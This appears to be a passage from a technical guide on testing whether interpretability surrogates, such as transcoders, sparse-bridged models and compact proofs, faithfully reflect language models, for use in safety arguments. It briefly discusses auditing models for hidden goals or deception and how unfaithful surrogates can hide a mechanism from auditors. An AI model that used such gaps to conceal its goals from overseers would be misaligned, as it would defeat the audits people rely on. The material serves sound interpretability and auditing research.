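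The 98.7% comes from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, in which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents store and retrieve facts about their users. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering a question from memory. Each prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, and they compared only the next token from the model and its replacement. In the second task, that token begins one of four permitted words, ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, agreed with its replacement on 148 of the 150 prompts, or 98.7%. For the three larger models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, agreement was 97.3%, 97.3% and 98.7%.

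With two mismatches in 150, the true mismatch rate on prompts of this kind could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. A more serious doubt is whether the error terms were switched off during the agreement test, because leaving them on would guarantee near-perfect agreement. The study uses local replacement models to trace features, and its description of the test omits this detail. The average divergence between the two sets of probabilities was only 0.0004, which would be remarkably low if 28 layers of approximations had fed into one another.

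Mao and colleagues detected no features that caused the smallest model to extract facts, and they cite the 98.7% figure to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. This argument has some force only if the test left out the error terms, because with them included, even a transcoder that had learned nothing would have passed.

Mazur and colleagues replaced 32 of an image generator's MLPs at once, without error terms, and left attention and scaling to run as usual. They replaced both MLPs, one for the picture and one for the text, in each of the first 16 blocks and left the other 41 blocks unchanged. They then compared the original and surrogate models' final data just before it was converted into a visible picture. The mean cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The pictures kept their overall composition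 but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Such a surrogate could support a claim about what objects the generator draws, but hardly one about whether it can reproduce a readable signature.

No one appears to have published a whole-model agreement rate for any leading language model of 2026. The newer measurements come from much smaller open models, and Barez and colleagues still cited the 50% from March 2025 in November 2026. The design of newer models may make a close fit harder to achieve. Many leading open models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, advise against transcoders that are too narrow for the layer they imitate, which they say rules out transcoders for mixtures of experts in practice.

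### When layer error and output error disagree

Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish two kinds of fit. Reconstruction is how well a surrogate predicts the output of each MLP. Replacement is how well the whole model performs with the surrogate in place. They measure replacement by the divergence between this model's next-token probabilities and the original's, and by how often the two models' top tokens agree.

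Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler surrogate, which keeps the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP and sets the others to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this surrogate did badly at both reconstruction and matching the original model's probabilities, as Ameisen and colleagues had found for another model. Its reconstruction was worse than a constant guess. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected surrogate matched the original model's probabilities better than the transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was still much larger than theirs. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error without improving the match in probabilities. The pattern held across the open models they tested.

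The comparison is somewhat biased towards the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to match the final probabilities, whereas researchers usually train transcoders only to match each layer. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training goal. Someone who chose between the two surrogates by reconstruction error would still pick the one that reproduced the model's output less accurately.

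Replacement models that fit well can also differ in their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on the same layer, each with a million features but with different random starting values. Only about 22,000 features in one had a close counterpart in the other, and these made up 14% of all feature activations. If a safety argument depends on a particular feature, it is worth checking that the feature reappears after retraining.

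### A sparse model linked to a dense one

Transcoders simplify an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained language models that were simpler from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

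They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model, which is an ordinary model in which almost every weight is non-zero. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections.

A sparse model trained on its own is a different model, and nothing ties its steps to those of the dense model that people use. To create a tie, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a series of bridges to an existing dense model. There is a bridge before every attention step and every MLP. Each one has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Besides predicting text well, the linked model has to meet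 three requirements:

- The translations must be accurate. The encoder's output must be close to the sparse model's own activations, and the decoder's output must be close to the dense model's.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model finishes from the translated activations, the final probabilities must be close to the dense model's.
- If the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, the final probabilities must also be close to the dense model's.

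The second and third requirements are stricter than matching final outputs, because the sparse model must be able to take over, or hand over, at every layer. However, training covers only the mixtures with a single switch between models. A four-layer model has eight steps, four of attention and four MLPs, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose which model performs each step.

Gao and colleagues tested the bridge on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. They found a value in the sparse model that encodes whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. They changed it from double to single, translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a value that distinguishes lines ending in a colon from other lines, and the dense model's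 probability of writing a colon rose, but less steeply. The results suggest that the bridge can carry a meaningful change from the sparse model to the dense one, though two tasks on a small model are a preliminary test, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

Even without a bridge, the sparse models also led to a correct prediction about dense models. One sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error.

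The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest training a linked sparse model only on an important subject, such as refusal or deception. That would take less computation, but the bridging claim would cover only that subject, and someone would still have to show that the dense model doesn't behave deceptively on text outside it.

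### What each measure of fit supports

| Measure | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error at each layer | The features predict the MLP outputs well on similar text | Whether the remaining errors change the answer |
| Top-token agreement, without error terms | The two models usually prefer the same next token on similar prompts | Less likely tokens, long answers and other kinds of prompt |
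| Divergence in probabilities, without error terms | The two models' next-token probabilities are close on average | Rare prompts on which they differ greatly |
| Exact match of a local model | The software adds the error terms correctly | Whether the transcoder is any good |
| Replacement and completeness scores | Features account for a stated share of the graph for one prompt | Whether the original model uses those features, and why it attends where it does |
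| Low bridge losses | Activations translate well, and either model can finish what the other began | Mixtures with several switches, and subjects outside the training text |

Top-token agreement is a weak basis for claims about rare failures. If the original model refuses a request 90% of the time and its replacement 99.9%, they agree on the most likely response, but the original fails to refuse 100 times as often. Agreement on single tokens is also weak evidence of agreement on a whole answer. If the models agree on each token 98.7% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree on all of the next 100 tokens only 27% of the time.

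Even for claims about the top token alone, the original model's failure rate on the test prompts can exceed the replacement's by as much as the rate at which the two disagree. This gap can be up to 50 percentage points at 50% agreement and up to 1.3 points at 98.7%, provided the test left out the error terms.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A surrogate's score is therefore more informative when compared with the score of a nearly random surrogate.

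## Test whether the surrogate works the way the system does

A replacement model can match the original's outputs but reach them by different steps, just as different programs can sort the same list. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting to explain why this matters more for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, whereas a transcoder describes what the layer does with its input. The transcoder's calculation can agree with the layer's on the training text but give different answers on other text.

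Transcoders do have one safeguard, since they have to match the original after every MLP and not only at the end. This helps because two sorting programs that hold the same list in memory after every step are probably the same program. But Olah's toy model shows that the safeguard can fail even within a single layer.

### A feature that the original never had

The toy network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number:

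y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If x is −0.4, one neuron gives 0 and the other gives 0.4. Olah trained transcoders to imitate this network on lists whose entries were either zero or random values between −1 and 1. They found the original solution, with two features per number.

Olah then made 5% of the training lists the same list, p, which has a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. The original network treats p like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised p when the original had not.

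Such a feature forms only when there is both repetition and sparsity pressure. The original solution uses three active features for p, while the special feature replaces all three. If the sparsity penalty is λ per active feature and p makes up a share r of the training data, the special feature lowers the average penalty by about 2λr, which is zero if either λ or r is zero. This fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether these features form. Ordinary text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences.

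The resulting errors appear on inputs close to p. Suppose the special feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places, while the other features are inactive. For p this gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each place, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the transcoder outputs 0.9 in all three places, but the correct output is 0.9, 1 and 1.

### Matching derivatives

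In the original network, a small change to the first number affects only the first output. With the special feature, it affects three. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities, which lists how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. Olah's remedy adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J(original) − J(transcoder)‖²

Computing the full table for every training example would take too much compute, so the method shifts the input slightly in a random direction and compares how the two outputs change. In the toy model, this removed the special feature, but the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

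Matching the Jacobian is only a partial remedy. A transcoder can improve the match artificially by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the derivatives with almost no loss of sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Olah believes that large networks spread one concept over several neurons that also represent other concepts, which adds many small side effects to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary.

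Derivatives can also be used to test existing transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of six published transcoders for Gemma 3 with those of the original MLPs. In the late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the simple surrogate's, which keeps only the most active neurons.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more direct check on a network whose true features are known. A transcoder reproduced the layer's output with a normalised error of 0.01, but the directions its features wrote in had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the output with an error of 1% while the error in its features is much larger.

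### A surrogate that skips a step

Features in a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to later layers, which gives them another way to misrepresent the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

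- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 − (−1) − 1 = 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. So e + f is 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the two results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

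A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, and comparing outputs could not reveal this because there are no other inputs to try.

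Deleting the second-layer neuron from the original network reveals a step that is missing from the transcoder. Nothing else in the network writes i, so without that neuron the network can no longer give the answer. The transcoder has no active feature in that layer, which implies that no separate step happens there.

Two layers sometimes build up the same quantity together, in which case a single feature that writes to both is a fair summary. To rule this out, researchers can change the first layer's output before the second layer uses it. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so that e and g are 1 and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Setting e to zero after the first layer has run makes the original's i fall to 0, but the transcoder's i stays at 1 because its first-layer features have already written it.

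The usual training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalizes each active feature, but writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the combined length of everything the feature writes. A feature that writes one unit to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one unit to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. An ordinary transcoder can't take this shortcut because it writes only to its own layer. When the researchers trained one for each layer of the same network, the second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the original neuron does.

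Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in their 18-layer model. When the model completed an analogy about capital cities, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder had merged the Copenhagen features into its first layer, so its graph could not show this reinforcement.

### Indirect evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

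Nobody knows all the true steps in a real language model, so the evidence that transcoders skip steps in such models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained under matching conditions had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted word came from the first two layers, while the ordinary transcoders' contribution built up steadily through the network.

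The two surrogates also gave different accounts of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, where the next word after a list of verbs is "sell". According to the ordinary transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs combine with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features in the model changed its prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect with an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the model had memorised the text.

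The steering results favour the ordinary transcoders' account but aren't conclusive. The model may still rely on memory for this passage, and the ordinary transcoders may show steps the model doesn't take. Different teams trained the two Gemma surrogates, so some of the differences between them may come from the training methods. A lookup table needs few features for 16 inputs but may need far too many for ordinary language. The evidence shows that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for skipping steps and that they sometimes do so, but not how often this happens in large models.

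### Change a value in both models

The test that exposed the shortcut also works for other surrogates. Researchers change an internal value in both the surrogate and the original, then compare the downstream effects.

In one common version, the interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace an internal value with the one it had on a different input, the source. The surrogate predicts the network's new answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, define interchange-intervention accuracy as the percentage of these predictions that match the network's behaviour. In the notation of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this accuracy is 1 − L(S) when every question is an interchange intervention and the discrepancy is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

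This score needs a baseline, such as the score of a surrogate that always predicts no change. In the XOR network, suppose researchers pick the base and source at random from the 16 inputs and swap e and f. The original's answer then depends on a XOR b from the source and c XOR d from the base, while the cross-layer transcoder still gives the answer for the base. The two answers differ only if c XOR d is true in the base and a XOR b differs between base and source. Each condition holds half the time, so the accuracy is 75%, even though the surrogate lacks the step entirely and is wrong on every swap that changes the original's answer.

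### Perturbation results for the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues ran several such tests on their 18-layer model. In one, they took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The influence the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graphs were therefore a fairly good guide to which effects would be large, although a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were right.

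In a broader test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared how the activations moved. One layer later, the two movements had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because at a cosine similarity of 0.8 the squared error is at least 36% (1 − 0.8²) of the true movement's squared size, whatever the length of the predicted movement.

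As errors compounded over further layers, the predicted direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, and its predicted size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors come from holding constant the factors by which the model rescales its activations. Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful by these measures, even though they matched the original model's next token more often. Someone who chose a transcoder by output agreement alone could therefore pick a less faithful one.

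Some successful interventions are also less informative than they look. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C making a certain word more likely. Suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because A feeds into B through fixed weights. A better test is whether C and the probability of the word change too. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried the change at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to alter the output. These tests are much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

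The size of an effect can also depend heavily on the surrogate. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to test whether open models plan their rhymes, by trying to redirect the models to a different word. The factor by which the best intervention raised that word's probability varied by more than six orders of magnitude, depending on the transcoder, not the model. Large factors can be misleading, as one intervention multiplied the probability by 33,860 but raised it only to 0.009. The study recommends reporting the starting and final probabilities and checking what the model writes.

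People without access to the weights can still intervene on the input. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and measured how the answers of eleven language models shifted. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variance in the other's, but its shifts accounted for only 45%. The open models had very similar average attention patterns (typically 90%), yet one model's attention accounted for about 0.5% of the variance in another's shifts. Internal similarity is therefore weak evidence about causes unless someone has checked that the similar part affects the answer.

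### Controls on random networks

An explanation method can also produce convincing results for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. An analysis that was standard at the time linked parts of the salmon's brain to social emotions.

The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

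p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network's score, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper applied this to probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an early language model. The probes did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. Another experiment predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The R² was already about 0.45 before the first layer of the network ran, and still about 0.38 after the names passed through every layer of a randomised copy. The trained network did only slightly better, although the difference was clear by the last layers. A comparison with guessing would have attributed to the network information that was already in the words.

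For a replacement model, the equivalent control is to fit a transcoder to a randomised network and run the same tests on it. If the explanation scores as well on the randomised network, the score is not evidence of a mechanism that the original learned. Researchers also have to say what they randomised, because a control that keeps the original word representations tests something different from one that replaces them.

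### Incompatible explanations that fit equally well

An explanation can pass a random control even when a different explanation fits equally well, a problem called non-identifiability. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always resolve this. In the fire alarm with two wires, the circuit with only wire A and the circuit with only wire B fit equally well and are equally simple.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this problem because they need different remedies. With underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between very different explanations. The main remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. With overdetermination, as in the alarm, the target itself contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. The main remedy is to test more interventions, such as forcing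 each wire on in turn.

In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidates apart, because a backup mechanism may operate only in certain contexts. A backup can also take over when researchers delete a component, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the component had no role.

When several explanations remain after testing, the paper recommends reporting all of them. A safety argument can still be used if its conclusion is true under every remaining explanation. For example, "the bell rings when there is smoke" is true whether the circuit has wire A, wire B or both, but "cutting wire A disables the alarm" is true only if the circuit has wire A alone.

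### The dispute over subspace interventions

Networks often store a quantity as a combination of many neurons, so researchers may want to change a direction in the activations instead of a single neuron. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns which direction to swap. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that such swaps can create an "interpretability illusion" by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

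Their toy network has one input x, three internal values and an output equal to x:

- H1 = x
- H2 = 0
- H3 = x
- output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

The signal normally travels through H3, because the output ignores H1, and H2 is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally changes the internal values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source input's output even though H3 hasn't changed. A researcher might therefore wrongly conclude that the network stores its signal in H1 and H2.

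Makelov and colleagues proposed checking for this by removing the part of the direction that the next layer ignores. If the effect becomes much smaller, they consider the direction suspect. Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of the search method, applied their formal version of the check to H3 alone, which both sides accept as the correct answer. Swapping H3 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the removal. The same calculation for the suspect direction gives 2.6, so the correct direction does worse on the check than the wrong one.

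Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that these swaps reveal facts about how a network represents information, and they see no reason why its activations shouldn't vary along directions that the next layer ignores. Rejecting every swap that produces internal values no input could produce, such as (3, 2, 1), would not solve the problem, because it would also rule out swapping H3 alone, which gives (1, 0, 5).

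Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, Makelov and colleagues found directions in the MLPs that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by up to 46.7% on one measure. But the interchange-intervention accuracy for those layers was at most 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search in the residual stream, the accuracy reached about 70%.

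This is a strong reply to the proposed check and to that experiment, but the original worry remains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists subspace swaps among the methods that can mislead by activating alternative pathways. The H1 and H2 result correctly predicts what the network will do if someone makes that swap, but it is wrong about how the network works when nobody intervenes, so whether it is a mistake depends on which of these the claim is about.

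### Whether faithfulness matters beyond prediction

Some researchers care about unfaithful surrogates only because they may give wrong predictions on new inputs. Others consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction. The two programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n agree on every input, but an account of how one works would be false of the other.

For a safety argument, much of this disagreement disappears if the surrogate must also predict the effects of interventions. If two mechanisms respond alike to every input and to every change anyone might make, which one the system uses doesn't affect its safety. The two adding programs don't meet that condition, because only one has a running total that someone could change. Fine-tuning and pruning also change the internals, so a surrogate that is right about every input can still be wrong about a later version of the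 model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a model that is useful for answering stated questions. Realists can still look for the one true algorithm under this view, but they need evidence that singles out one explanation, so they also face the problem of non-identifiability.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that matching outputs is a purely behavioural criterion. Two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in tests count as equally faithful by this criterion, even if the readable parts of the replacement model correspond to nothing in the original. They compare this to biologists who study a laboratory animal and assume it resembles the species they care about. The criticism applies to anyone who relies on agreement rates alone, but less to Ameisen and colleagues,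 who test faithfulness with perturbations.

Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions on the original model provide a better check. In their example, the question is about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In a replacement model's explanation, a feature for Texas leads to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test, because the answer came from the original model. But the features still belong to the surrogate, so the test still depends on the surrogate, though to a lesser degree.

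Their main target is the natural-language autoencoder, which scores a description of an activation by how well a second network can reconstruct the activation from it. Suppose the description says that an activation occurs at words of apology, and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the part about apologies is enough for the reconstruction, the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. A high score is therefore evidence that the description identifies the activation, but not that it correctly says what the activation does.

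The developers of these autoencoders advise users to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest in the cases that matter most, such as hidden goals, where nobody has an independent record of the truth. They propose that descriptions separate the identifying part from the claim about function, and that auditors accept the claim about function only after it has passed an intervention test. The reconstructing network makes such tests easier because it can turn an edited description into a change to the model's activations. In one experiment, editing the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and applying the resulting change made the model end its line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but not that "plan" is the right word for it.

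### Which safety claims need a faithful mechanism

A surrogate doesn't have to work the way the real system does to support claims about average performance, as long as the tests cover the conditions of use. The same is true for claims about rare failures or worst cases if they rest on a suitable error bound or on enough runs of the real system.

How a surrogate works matters when a claim covers untested inputs, where agreement with the system can drop. The simplified bracket-matching networks, for example, agreed less with the original on new structures. If the surrogate follows the same steps as the system, that is a reason to expect them to keep agreeing, but it does not guarantee it, because a faithful surrogate can still contain errors that grow on unusual inputs.

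To support a claim about an intervention, a surrogate must be faithful along the path that the change will take. The perturbation results for the 18-layer model suggest that its replacement can predict effects over about one layer, but not reliably over many. If researchers can make the change in the original model, though, even an unfaithful surrogate can help them choose which feature to turn off. They can then measure the result directly, so the evidence for the claim comes from the original model.

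A surrogate must be most faithful when it is used to claim that a mechanism is absent. An auditor who searched the second layer of the XOR transcoder for a calculation would find no active features, even though the original network computes its final step in that layer.

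## Use a simplified account to prove something about the original network

A surrogate can pass many tests and still be unfaithful. One way around this is to use the surrogate only as a guide to a proof about the original network. Whenever the proof replaces part of the network with something simpler, it adds an error term at least as large as any error the replacement could cause. If the surrogate is wrong, the error terms grow and the proof establishes very little, but whatever it does establish is still true of the original network.

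*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach. In each proof, a program called the verifier calculates a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number can't be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. In a later version, from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the verifier also takes a written explanation of the network, and this bound must hold even if the explanation is false.

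A verifier that always returns zero meets this requirement but is useless. One that runs the network on every possible input returns the exact accuracy but may take far too long. A good explanation lets a verifier return a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. The record of the computation is part of the proof, so less computation means a shorter, or more compact, proof.

### Transformers that pick the largest number

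Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs was 99.92%.

Each transformer's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1, then copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, which is just enough for the transformer to output 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

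Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies, which use it to different degrees.

| What the verifier checks | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Combinations of two numbers, without the regrouping described below | 34.9% | 2 million |

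The second strategy relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To prove that the network is right about 10, 20, 50, 30, it is enough to prove that it is right about every simpler list that keeps the largest number and the last one and uses at most one other number from the original. Two such lists are 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. The verifier therefore never needs to handle more than three different numbers at once. The accuracy it can prove drops by a few percentage points because it counts an input as wrong if any of its simpler lists might fail in any order.

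The shorter proofs lose more because they calculate parts of the network separately and then combine the worst results. For example, suppose two parts contribute y and −y to a score, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but their separate minimums are 0 and −10, so this method proves only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues recovered much of the loss by regrouping the terms, putting most of what depends on y in one part before the verifier computes the minimums. This raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

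The same strategies worked on 604 more transformers, which pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. By checking combinations of three numbers, the verifier proved average accuracies of 94.1% for 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, in under two minutes. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which no computer could do.

Running the network on a few thousand random inputs is a better way to measure accuracy alone. It would give a much closer estimate than 88.4%, with a small chance that the sample is misleading. The proof removes that chance, and its bound also indicates how much of the network the explanation accounts for.

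### More faithful explanations and tighter bounds

The attention head's scores form a 64-by-64 table, with one score for each pairing of a possible last number and a number the head could attend to. Some of the shorter proofs replace this table with its strongest single pattern, which is roughly that larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

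The ratio varied between transformers, so Gross and colleagues could compare more and less faithful explanations while keeping the proof strategy, and therefore the proof's length, the same. The more the main pattern dominated, the closer the bound was to the true accuracy. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

bound / true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.0002 × ratio

Raising the ratio from 500 to 750 would thus raise the proved share of the accuracy from 54% to 59%. The line explains only 41% of the variation, so much else matters besides faithfulness in this one respect.

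### Why small unexplained terms give a loose bound

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. Replacing the finished table with one pattern causes little error. Replacing each of the four matrices with one pattern takes less computation, but the proof has to allow for the four errors combining in the worst way. Gross and colleagues found that this allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound was worthless.

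In practice, the errors in a simplified account partly cancel. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 1 typically add up to about 10, but they could add up to 100, and a proof has to use 100 unless someone can show that they cancel. Sometimes the only way to show this is to multiply out the matrices, the long calculation that the proof was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network cancel, and they suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case.

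Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how the error bound passes from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K limits how much the layer can amplify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and more than 10 after ten.

### Follow-up work through 2026

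The number-picking transformers have no MLPs, but in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to an MLP with 512 neurons. Its transformer adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 50 + 20 = 11. They found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so together they approximate an integral. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height changes by at most twice the horizontal distance. This limits the error of each rectangle, and adding up these limits in a single pass over the neurons gives a limit on the total error for every input.

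The network uses rectangles to approximate an integral for each of four main curves. Yip and colleagues proved upper limits of between 0.48 and 0.70 on the integral's relative error, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. The proof shows that the integral explains a substantial part of what the MLP does, because a surrogate that always returned zero would have a relative error of 1. But the limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors, mainly because Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove that errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

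Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network for which the explanation is exactly true.
2. For each input, find the idealised network's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score.
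3. Calculate the most by which the differences between the two networks could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

As with the hospital's safety margin, the original network must be right on every input counted in the last step. The idealised network is symmetrical, so one run gives its margin on every input.

Across 100 trained networks, the proved lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4%, and the verifier took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and near zero for roughly half. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation in identifiable ways.

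They also wrote a verifier based on an older explanation of the same kind of network, but it proved nothing about any of the networks. They don't treat this as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a program may add larger error terms than necessary. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound is only weak evidence against it. The intervention tests previously used to support the older explanation were weak evidence for it, because they gave similar results on a network that it could not describe.

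In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, to compare compact proofs with three other approaches, including sparse autoencoders. They judged compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings, so this isn't an outside assessment.

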